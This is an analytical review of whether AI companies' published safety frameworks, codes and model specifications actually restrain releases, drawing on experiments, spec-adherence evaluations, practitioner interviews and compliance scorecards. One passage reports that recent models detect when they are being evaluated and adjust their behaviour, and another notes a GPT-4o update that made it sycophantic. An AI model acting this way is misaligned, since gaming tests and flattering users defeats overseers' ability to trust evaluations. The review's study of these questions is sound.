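A threshold restrains a company only if it means the same thing at the next release. Companies can rewrite their frameworks, as xAI did in August 2025, but the meaning of a term can also change while the text stays the same. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. A company that had promised to cooperate with governments on "safety" could then keep its promise while discussing a narrower set of harms.

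Some promises depend on a concept that has never had a stable meaning. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if it came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, but Belsunces Gonçalves points out that the concept has no clear definition. If OpenAI and a competitor disagree about what counts as AGI, they will also disagree about whether the promise applies. A threshold of 50 hacking tasks is much narrower, but a tester can tell when a model has crossed it.

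Most safety commitments rely on tests, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that recent models detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. In the imaginary company, the gate would still work as its engineers designed it, with every signature in order, but the score would become a less and less reliable guide to what customers would receive. This failure is more like the empty collectors than the Christmas Eve dredging, because the promise can stop working without anyone breaking it.

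### Newcomers

An arrangement that satisfies all its members can still fail because of someone outside it. Pollock and Williams cite a warning by Ulrik Jørgensen and Ole Sørensen that other actors and factors may still enter, even where the relevant actors seem to share a stable set of beliefs. The people who build an arrangement decide who counts as relevant, and they may leave out the person who later upsets it.

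In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 and let anyone download its weights. R1 competed with systems that American laboratories sold only through their own services. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen original Seoul signatories and had made no Seoul promise that the release could break. People from companies inside the arrangement can also start or join new ones. After leaving Anthropic, Schulman joined Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati launched in February 2025.

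A newcomer changes what another company gains by using its software gate, even though the gate itself stays the same. If a similar model is already free to download, the company reduces danger less by withholding its own but loses just as many customers, so a manager who wants an exception has a better argument than before. The strength of that argument depends on the capability, and a company may still have a strong reason to withhold a model that is well ahead of anything a newcomer offers.

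A release like R1 therefore puts pressure on commitments, but it does not prove that any company abandoned one. Proof would require a case in which a company planned to hold a model back and dropped the plan because a competitor had released something similar.

### What has held despite the changes

Some parts of the arrangement have lasted through changes of staff, owners and government. In March 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4 with a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic and Google now publish similar reports with their main models. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

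They also give people outside a company something to rely on. A customer who expects a system card will notice if one is missing. This is how a habit becomes a requirement in van Lente's sense. But a company can write the card after it has decided to release the model, and then even a stable routine doesn't affect the decision.

Thresholds have converged less than their names suggest. Meta can't release a model that it rates as High, but OpenAI can if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The two companies also rate different things, since Meta's rating describes a model's risk and OpenAI's describes its capability. Shared vocabulary makes the policies easier to compare, but it isn't a common rule that would reassure one company about what the other will do.

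Uncertainty may strengthen some promises. Pollock and Williams expect organisations that sell predictions to flourish in highly uncertain, fast-changing fields, and Melchester Council's call to Gartner illustrates why. A bank that cannot test an AI model for every danger itself may likewise rely on the developer's published policy.

Belsunces Gonçalves extends the argument about uncertainty with the term "deep hype", meaning promises of civilisational change set so far in the future that nobody can check them now. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that uncertainty about what AGI is and when it will come sustains attention and investment, and adds, drawing on earlier studies of hype, that broad promises recover from disappointment more easily than narrow ones because their promoters can reinterpret them. The paper is theoretical and based on statements by people who promote AGI. It documents what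 they promised, but its account of why investors kept paying is an interpretation, and investors may simply have expected good returns from the products already on sale.

If the argument about broad promises is right, a promise to develop AI "responsibly" may outlast any change of staff, strategy or government. The 50-task limit is much easier to break, and for the same reason it has a better chance of changing a release. So a commitment's age is poor evidence of its strength.

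### Visions of general AI, and signs of strain

The most stable expectation in the industry may be that someone will build AGI. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about a thousand words long and Amodei's about ten thousand, and Amodei hedges far more, but Barkett found the same four moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet while making prophecies, presents AGI as the next step in history, concedes risks within an optimistic story, and makes his company seem central to the good outcome without presenting it as a business.

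The last of these moves resembles the researchers' strategy at St Brieuc. A company that convinces people that a good future depends on it has made itself an obligatory passage point. That belief could support safety commitments by giving the company a reputation for responsibility to protect. It could also undermine them, because executives could argue that safety depends on the responsible company staying ahead, and that a delay that lets a competitor overtake it would make the world less safe. They could then present a broken promise as loyalty to the company's purpose.

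Barkett's close reading shows that the two texts share these features. The further claim that the likeness reflects the position the two companies occupy is an interpretation, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of it. These causes cannot be separated by comparing only two essays. Barkett also says the method cannot establish how audiences received the essays, so it does not show whether the visions changed how anyone acted, including the companies' own staff.

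*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* looks at the institutions around AI instead of the rhetoric. It rates six governance arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories, against six criteria on a scale from "strong" to "failing". The two criteria most consistently under strain are legitimacy, which requires reasons that the people affected could accept, and non-domination, which requires that those people can contest decisions. Resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, seems to depend more on how well the institution is designed.

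If that pattern is real, laboratories could design sturdier commitments, for instance by requiring signatures from two separate teams so that one resignation or one bad test would not disable the gate. However, the ratings are the judgements of one analyst, who also devised the criteria. The paper presents its patterns as hypotheses and acknowledges that its sample cannot show whether highly capable AI strains institutions or the institutions that oversee it happen to be weaker for other reasons.

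The paper's description of American medical regulation is better supported, because the powers it lists are on the public record. By early 2025 the Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. It reviews evidence of safety before a device goes on sale, and it can later order a recall or withdraw its authorisation. The approval process is an obligatory passage point that the manufacturer does not control, so a new chief executive or investor there cannot remove it. A laboratory's voluntary release gate lacks that protection, because the company that created it can also remove it.

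## Controlled tests: codes shown to engineers and documents used to train models

Nobody can observe the same company both with and without a commitment, but researchers can make a similar comparison on a smaller scale. They can show an ethics code to some engineers and not to others, or train two models on different texts.

### Engineers who read a code of ethics

The best-known experiment on engineers used the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen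 at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the backbone was the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then read the same 11 vignettes, which are short descriptions of a situation, and for each one picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers based most of the vignettes on dilemmas that programmers had posted online. In one, the participant could copy company data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

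The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, among students or professionals. The researchers tracked whether the students opened the code, and excluding the two who had apparently not read it did not change the result. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during inspections. Judging by the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have written software to cheat a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

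This doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the study was small. The paper contains no power calculation (an estimate of how large an effect a study could reliably detect), but the group sizes allow a rough one. For a vignette in which half of the professionals in the control group would choose the questionable action, the study had an 80% chance of detecting the code's effect only if the code cut that share to about 24%. If the code had cut it to 40%, the study would have missed the change more than 80% of the time. These figures are for a single vignette. The researchers tested 11 and corrected for that, which lowers the chances of detection further.

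The control group had also just read that their new employer had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore measured the effect of reading a code in addition to that general assurance. Participants might have answered differently if the company had never mentioned ethics.

Knowing about a news story seemed to matter more than seeing the code of ethics. Nineteen students recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of them would have written the cheating software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of such scandals could influence them. But the study did not randomise which students knew about Volkswagen, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

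McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where people had a code, and two that found no significant effect. *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a 2019 review of AI guidelines, brought the ACM experiment into the debate about AI and added that companies rarely give engineers the power to raise ethical concerns. Searches turn up no replication, and apparently nobody has run a comparable experiment on people who build AI models. The ACM experiment, a single study of 168 people recruited as software developers and students, is weak evidence that AI ethics guidelines do nothing.

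### One person's answer and a company's release

Even a large effect in such an experiment would be weak evidence about how a company decides whether to release a model. The participants answered alone, and nobody lost a bonus or a customer by choosing the honest option. They also reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would do. The researchers settled for intentions because the people they interviewed beforehand did not want to discuss their own ethical dilemmas.

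A release decision involves many people, some of whom can overrule others. McNamara and colleagues mention that software engineers at Volkswagen objected to their managers about the cheating devices, but the company kept using them. A code that persuaded every engineer to object would have made no difference there unless it also changed how managers responded.

A code may help most by giving employees something to cite when they refuse a manager. The experiment could also have missed this effect, because the vignettes included no manager to refuse and no colleague to support the refusal. The ACM code states general values, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of a numerical limit, such as 50 hacking tasks out of 100.

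Software developers have begun to write rules for AI agents that write code. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, searched 40,079 files that configure such agents in 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 30 categories of ethical consideration, written as concrete rules for the agent. Most concerned the project's developers and maintainers, whereas public ethics frameworks are mainly about users and society. The study did not test whether the agents follow the rules. These rules instruct a finished model, but a laboratory can also use a document to train one.

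### From a written principle to a trained model

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper by Anthropic researchers, introduced the method. Until then, developers had mostly paid people to compare pairs of answers, then trained the model to produce the kind they preferred. With this method, the model does part of that work itself, guided by written principles.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to secretly read a partner's messages, and the assistant drafts an answer that recommends spyware. The researchers prompt the assistant to criticise its draft using a principle, such as one about privacy, and then to rewrite it. In the new answer, the assistant declines to help and explains why. The researchers train the assistant on many such rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers use these choices to train a scoring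 model, and then train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

The researchers used human judgements of helpfulness but no human labels for harmfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. One stated aim was to avoid collecting new labels whenever the developer changed its objective. Editing a principle and repeating the process produces different training data, so the text is literally an input to the engineering.

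Training models on documents also allows a much cleaner test than any company's history, because a lab can train two models the same way on different principles. Anthropic did this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology. About a thousand Americans contributed principles, and Anthropic compared a model trained on the public's list with one trained on its own. The two lists overlapped by roughly half (Abiri 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. The different principles are the most likely cause of the difference in bias. This is good evidence that a text can change a model, although it comes from an experiment and not a product on sale.

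Anthropic now uses its constitution more in training. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the text to write conversations where the constitution might be relevant, write answers that fit the constitution's values, and rank possible answers. The company can then train later models on this material. The intended effect is what MacKenzie calls Barnesian, because Anthropic uses a description of Claude to make Claude more like the description.

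OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024. It covers what a model should do when instructions from OpenAI, software developers and users conflict, which rules nobody can override, and how the model should behave by default. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wrote the Spec mainly for people to read, and that no single training method covers everything in it. One method OpenAI uses is deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of safety rules and how to reason about them before it answers.

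OpenAI's existing practices also shape the Spec. OpenAI describes much of the Spec as a summary of work its staff had already done on behaviour, safety and policy. It usually aims to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of what its models do. If training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI may change either one. A model can therefore match the Spec because OpenAI wrote the Spec to match the model. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out that outsiders do not know which version OpenAI used to train a given model, so they have trouble telling whether the behaviour or the text came first.

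### Testing models against their developers' own texts

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published descriptions of how models should behave. It used 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from the 2022 rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generated test prompts, and the researchers kept 20 for each statement, or 2,360 in all. In one test of the statement that models should be "rationally optimistic", a student who has failed an exam asks for encouragement, and an answer that guarantees success breaks the rule.

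Their main measure is deliberately lenient. A developer's model has to satisfy the developer's own text, as judged by one of the developer's own models. Anthropic's models complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures don't measure how often the models comply in ordinary use. Google's score is the hardest to interpret, because DeepMind wrote the Sparrow rules for a different system and it isn't clear that Google ever promised its later models would follow them.

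Some apparent failures were faults in the text or the judging. Under OpenAI's Spec, a model should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice, with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR on somebody who needed it, the judges marked them down for being too specific. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to a badly worded rule that the judges applied too literally. A specification can also contain contradictory rules, which no model can follow in full. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* addresses this problem.

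A high score doesn't show that the text caused the behaviour either. Anthropic's models scored higher overall even on OpenAI's Spec, though Anthropic presumably did not train them on a competitor's document. Any developer would want much of the behaviour these texts prescribe, such as honesty.

Unusual rules are more informative. Under OpenAI's Spec, refusals were supposed to be about a sentence long, with a brief apology and no preaching. OpenAI's models did well on this rule, while most other companies' models did badly, including Anthropic's, whose refusals were often long. A general wish to be responsible doesn't easily explain that pattern. But OpenAI may have written down a habit its models already had, so this result doesn't settle whether the text came first.

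Anthropic's test of a model called Claude Mythos Preview focuses on areas where the constitution's guidance differs from what a generally well-behaved model would do, according to the summary in *Constitutional Adherence*. An AI investigator gets 40 of these areas and constructs scenarios that force a choice between the two. Scores run from −3 for a clear violation to +3 for complete alignment, with 0 for a competent but unremarkable answer. Anthropic could learn more by running the same scenarios on another company's model. If that model scored as well as Claude, training on the constitution would probably not explain Claude's score.

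OpenAI published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), in March 2026. It used 596 prompts to cover 225 specific points in the Spec. In one prompt, a developer has told the model to answer every message with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model complies with the Spec only if it writes one. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%.

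Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the rise to changes in the Spec, because they judged older models against rules that OpenAI wrote after those models were trained. They also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. The prompts cover simple, everyday situations and leave out deliberate attempts to trick the model. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also did the grading. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading instructions against human judgements, but a grader may still favour answers like its own.

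Publishing such results is a step towards what Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, has asked for. He argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should explain how they get their models to follow a specification and report how far they succeed. Regular reports would at least let outsiders see whether a model's behaviour changed after its specification did.

### What a model's constitution binds

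Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue in *The Code Is Not the Law* that Claude's constitution places no limits on Anthropic, although the word "constitution" suggests limits on whoever is in charge. In a state, different people write, enforce and interpret the law, but Anthropic does all of this for Claude and can revise the text when it wants. Contracts and usage policies, not the constitution, bind the company and its customers. If a hospital builds its work around Claude, and Anthropic later changes what Claude refuses to do, the constitution gives the hospital no remedy.

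Anthropic's constitution also doesn't apply to every model. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The company told *Time* magazine that it would not necessarily train models for the American military on the same constitution. Abiri concludes that the document does not constrain the company, and points out that Anthropic relied on limits in its contract when it resisted the Pentagon's demands in February 2026. Anthropic disclosed the exemption, so it didn't break a promise, but nobody can infer from the published text how a military model will behave.

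Anthropic does not claim that the constitution is the only document governing Claude, as Klaassen and Schroeder acknowledge. It defends publishing the text mainly by arguing that people can then tell which of Claude's behaviours Anthropic intended. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*, views the constitution more favourably than Klaassen and Schroeder do, as a new approach to training that might also shape how AI is governed. Public criticism may well improve the next version, but Anthropic decides whether to accept it.

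The constitution seems to limit the company by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But it also asks Claude not to undermine Anthropic's ability to correct it through official channels, so if Claude refused a task that management wanted done, Anthropic could retrain it. The refusal might still be useful, because retraining takes time and involves staff who could object. Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that it hopes to make these mechanisms easier for outsiders to trust. The passage does not describe them, so for now outsiders have to take the company's word for them.

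OpenAI responds that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also depends on usage policies, monitoring and other safeguards. The Spec also includes promises about the company itself. OpenAI promises never to use the standing instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to make answers deliberately less objective, and says it does not aim to optimise answers for revenue. An auditor who sees only the model's answers cannot properly check these promises about conduct and intentions, because a slanted answer could result from a secret instruction or from a mistake in training.

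Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has made a model's release conditional on its following the company's published document. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in system cards. It can therefore release a model that falls short and still keep that promise by listing the shortcomings. OpenAI has long used other, more detailed tests of safety and capability to inform its release decisions, and Guo and Wolfe do not name a Spec score that would stop a launch. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree), contrary to the Spec. Ahmed and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed how it had weighted feedback in training.

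A developer could tie its published commitments to release decisions by promising not to release any model that scores below 85% on a fixed set of prompts. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.3 Instant would have missed that threshold by one percentage point, and OpenAI would have had to improve the model, delay it or explain why the promise no longer applied.

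## What practitioners report: interviews and surveys

A rule like that works only if somebody inside the company enforces it against colleagues who want to launch. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who do this work at technology companies, mostly on fairness and similar problems in commercial products. Interviewees said that colleagues agreed with them in principle but managers rarely let ethics delay a launch. Sociologists had explained this pattern long before AI companies began to publish principles.

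### Decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal policies partly to look legitimate to outsiders, while daily work often goes on much as before. They called this lasting gap between policy and practice decoupling. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI and illustrates it with the example of a school. A principal introduces a policy to improve teaching but seldom visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. The school may also play down its measures of achievement, so that nobody can tell whether the policy worked.

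The press and politicians want evidence that an AI company is responsible, while investors want new products. Publishing a list of principles helps with the press and costs little, but delaying a product to honour the list costs a lot, so the cheapest option is to publish the list and leave the product teams alone. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who wrote the principles may believe in them while a product manager whose promotion depends on launches assumes that ethics is another team's job.

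In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished between two ways a policy can fail. Staff may not follow it, which is a gap between policy and practice, or they may follow it and do little for its goal, which Bromley and Powell call means-ends decoupling. A laboratory that promised to test its models for racial bias and never ran the tests would show a gap between policy and practice. If it ran every test, filed the results and released the same model anyway, that would be means-ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell expect more means-ends decoupling where results are hard to measure, and Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is a good candidate. An auditor could easily miss it, because the company would have records proving that it ran the tests.

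### What ethics workers said about launches

The Stanford policy brief on companies that released principles and changed little is based on a paper by Ali and colleagues. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked, or had worked, on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. These events show how the industry discusses ethics, but companies don't make launch decisions there, so the study's evidence on those decisions comes from the interviews.

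Most product teams were friendly, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Sam (all names are pseudonyms), who had worked at a large technology company, said that nobody was antagonistic but that teams would tell her they had no time. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it interfered with a launch. Product teams also tended to ask for advice late, for example after training a model, when little time was left to change it.

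Ethics workers also found it hard to express fairness in numbers, while their companies judged teams on measures such as revenue or monthly users. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to find evidence that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He said he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. When another interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and such questions often had no clear answer. The lack of a clear threshold should be a smaller obstacle for staff who work under a safety framework.

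Frequent reorganisations made things worse, because ethics workers relied on personal contacts to get anything done. James had three bosses in three months.

Siva, a director at a large technology company, was one of the four interviewees from outside the field. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but a responsible AI team is unlikely to get its principles applied to a product if the product manager doesn't know the team exists.

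### Which arguments changed a product

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) asked more directly about products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers. They examined separately whether ethics staff had established regular practices and whether those practices changed what the company sold.

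Ethics staff had made real progress in changing practices. At some companies, they reviewed a product's documentation before launch and could require essential changes. One participant said one such review began as optional, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part, and became compulsory once leadership supported it. Other teams built fairness measures into the software that engineers used to compare versions of a product.

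They had much less influence on the products. Unlike measuring a problem, fixing it may disrupt a product team's plans by forcing it to drop a feature or lose a month. One engineer said of a new fairness measure that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". A scientist brought in by managers before a major launch was told that the team had three months and that it didn't matter what they found. This company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, so the case is close to pure means-ends decoupling.

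When product teams did change something, participants mostly credited legal risk, product quality or a public crisis. Legal risk was the most effective argument. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a regulatory requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Others argued that the change would improve the product, for instance because businesses won't buy a language model that invents facts. During elections and unrest, when the company was nervous, one engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, and the work grew into a wider project that continued afterwards.

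All three arguments would have been available even if the company had never published any principles. They are also close to three of the rival explanations for restraint: law, commercial readiness and a recent scandal. The most telling evidence comes from a product manager who worked on fairness and saw "virtually no way" to get the work done when there was no legal risk in the near or medium term and fairness would badly hurt product results. If the principles had much influence of their own, it should have shown in those cases.

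In one dispute that doesn't fit the three arguments, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests because people might misuse it. The product team considered the feature exciting and would not restrict it, but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Ahlawat and colleagues don't report which argument persuaded the team to accept them.

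Principles may also have had an effect that the workers themselves wouldn't mention. Suppose a company publishes principles and hires five people to apply them, who set up a release review. Two years later the reviewers make a product team remove a feature, and the only argument anybody uses is that customers will complain. The principles would be a cause of the change even though nobody cited them. Relatedly, Ayesha, whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, said that her team would not have existed without some support from the leadership. But a scandal could have led to both the principles and the team, and neither study traces where the teams came from.

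Such an effect might not last, either. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were laid off before the study began or after their interviews. One participant said these teams' work could disappear overnight. A compulsory review is more likely to survive such cuts than a team whose influence depends on its contacts.

### Aspirational talk

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen took a more hopeful view of the gap between words and conduct in a 2013 article on corporate social responsibility. They argued that "aspirational talk", by which they meant statements of ideals that a company has not yet reached, can help bring about improvement. Employees and journalists can quote an unmet ideal against the company, and a manager who has praised it in public will find it awkward to dismiss in private.

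A gap between principle and practice is therefore compatible with both theories. If the principle is working as an aspiration, though, the gap should shrink over time, and somebody should be citing the principle as it does. Without this test, a company's defenders could call any broken promise an aspiration and ask for more time.

Practitioners rarely described citing principles in the interviews. Kate, who had held ethics-related roles at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams because the words were loaded. Instead, she picked up the team's jargon and said she was there to help make a better product. Some participants in Ahlawat and colleagues' study likewise framed ethical questions as matters of product quality so that nobody would contest them. Neither paper describes a dispute that a worker won solely by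 citing a published principle.

The principles' vague wording may be part of the reason, since citing one in a meeting would hardly have changed a launch date. Khan, who had spent many years at a large technology company, said staff still had to work out "what it means for something to be socially beneficial".

This is fairly weak evidence against aspirational talk as a description of ordinary product work. Neither research team set out to study whether employees quote principles. Ahlawat and colleagues did not seek out legal and policy staff, who may be the people most likely to remind a product team of the company's public statements. A principle could also help without anyone quoting it, if a manager lets the ethics team get involved because she knows the company has endorsed its work.

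Quoting a published ideal to a manager can also be risky, and junior employees need to know that they can do it and keep their jobs. Dave started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he expected to be the one to find a serious problem around the time of a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he had to blow the whistle. Many interviewees cited Timnit Gebru, the AI researcher whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines, as proof of what could happen. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies research on safety in complex systems to AI, describes a good safety culture as one that allows a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety demands it. It also warns that a company cannot install such a culture as if it were a component.

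The theory fits better where employees act together or in public. Google staff quoted the company's old motto, "Don't be evil", when they protested over military work in 2018. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute had a more mixed result. The safety team did not get the chips, but when people familiar with the team spoke to Kahn, the promise made the story one about a broken commitment instead of a dispute over resources. In both cases the ideal was useful because people outside the team could see the gap between it and the company's conduct. Most disagreements about a product feature never reach people outside the team.

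### What a survey of 414 people measured

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how common any of this is. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024 for *Ethics Practices in AI Development*. They recruited 276 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies, and the rest through online forums and social media. Almost half were software developers, software architects or data scientists. The others included managers, testers, researchers and security experts. Of the 414 respondents, 107 had no experience developing AI.

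Respondents rated their familiarity with nine principles, such as privacy, fairness and accountability. Among those with AI development experience, 92% were at least somewhat familiar with data protection and the right to privacy, and 76% with democracy and the rule of law. About 68% said they always or often considered AI ethics principles in their work, and 12% said they rarely or never did.

These numbers are much more favorable than the interview findings, but they measure whether respondents knew and considered nine principles that Woersdoerfer had compiled from existing guidelines, not their employers' own commitments. A developer could know all nine without knowing what her company had promised. Respondents who reported "considering" a principle may have only thought about it briefly, or they may have cancelled a feature because of it.

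In the survey, respondents who scored one point higher on familiarity with the principles scored about 0.3 points higher on how often they said they considered them, with both measured on five-point scales. The estimate controls for experience, role and familiarity with government initiatives such as the EU AI Act. Baldwin and colleagues recommend more education, but this correlation alone does not show that teaching people the principles changes their work.

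However, surveys may find that developers who know the principles are more likely to apply them, even if reading the principles changed nothing about their work. A developer who already worries about biased data may read about fairness and check her data because of that worry, while a less worried colleague does neither. A strict employer could produce the same result by making staff both attend a course and run checks. To separate these explanations from an effect of the principles themselves, researchers would need to teach the principles to randomly chosen developers, as in the experiment with the ACM code, or at least follow the same people before and after their company adopts a list.

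Some of the other answers relate more directly to what practitioners do. Requirements analysts write down what a product has to do, so testers can check for any ethics principle they include. Of the 34 who answered, 56% said they always or often included ethics principles, and nearly a quarter said they rarely or never did. Around half of the managers said their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with ethics principles. Neither figure shows whether a product changed as a result.

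People's roles seem to affect how often they consider the principles more than how well they know them. Differences between roles accounted for 15.5% of the variation in how often people considered the principles, but about 3% of the variation in familiarity with them. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that the norms of a role shape behaviour more than individual knowledge does. This is consistent with the interviews, in which people who knew a lot about ethics had little influence over launches.

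One AI researcher's answer also shows that a rule can produce text and nothing more. Asked what went into the ethics statements in research papers, the researcher admitted to lying and to repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. Someone who only counted ethics statements would have recorded this person as complying. Only twelve researchers answered the question, so this answer can't be treated as typical.

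### Who did not answer

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them. These refusals could bias the results in either direction. People with a grievance may be more eager to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are. But people who saw a company ignore a serious warning may have signed the strictest agreements, in which case the worst cases would be missing.

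Memory and pride also affect the answers. Ahlawat and colleagues included people who had left the work up to three years earlier, and someone who lost their job may remember the company less kindly. Surveys tend to have the opposite bias, because few people like to admit that they never think about ethics. Baldwin and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by not mentioning ethics when they recruited. Many of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants also said that they had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. If a vice-president cited the company's principles in a private meeting, the people in these studies might never have heard about it.

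It is unclear how far the findings apply to the laboratories that build the most capable models. The interviews for both studies ended before Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and the interviewees mostly dealt with ranking systems, advertising and other features of large consumer or business products. A safety team at a frontier laboratory tests the model itself, often against a written threshold, and the company may describe safety as its reason for existing. Such a team has a clearer claim to be heard than a fairness team at a social media company. It may also face more pressure, since a delay affects the company's main product and competitors are close behind.

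Later research on ordinary companies is consistent with the interviews. Baldwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anka Reuel and colleagues, which found that companies' structures and policies may make them look better prepared for responsible AI than they are in practice. For frontier laboratories, some of the best-known accounts come from people who resigned. Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team that was promised the compute, wrote when he left in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint closely resembles what Sam and Morgan said about launches. But he was describing a dispute he had lost, and colleagues who thought the company had struck the right balance had less reason to post about it.

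The month after Leike left, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections, which focus on illegal activity, were not enough because many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Those protections may also not cover an employee who reports that a laboratory broke a voluntary commitment, since breaking it may not be illegal.

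## Scorecards that compare promises with public conduct

Researchers can compare a company's promises with what it publishes even when employees cannot speak. Since 2023, several groups have done this by scoring companies on long lists of questions. Their scorecards cover many more companies than interviews could, and readers can check the scores against the published documents. But each company decides what to publish, so it controls most of the evidence.

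### Thirty indicators for eight promises

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and asked whether each of the 16 signatories had published enough to show that it did what the excerpt promised. (Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.) Two researchers independently scored all 480 yes-or-no items and agreed on 363 of them, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or newspaper reports.

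The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, and Apple came last with four, or 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (A table in the same paper gives 23%. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data analysis company, which gets all three security points in the table and none in the text.)

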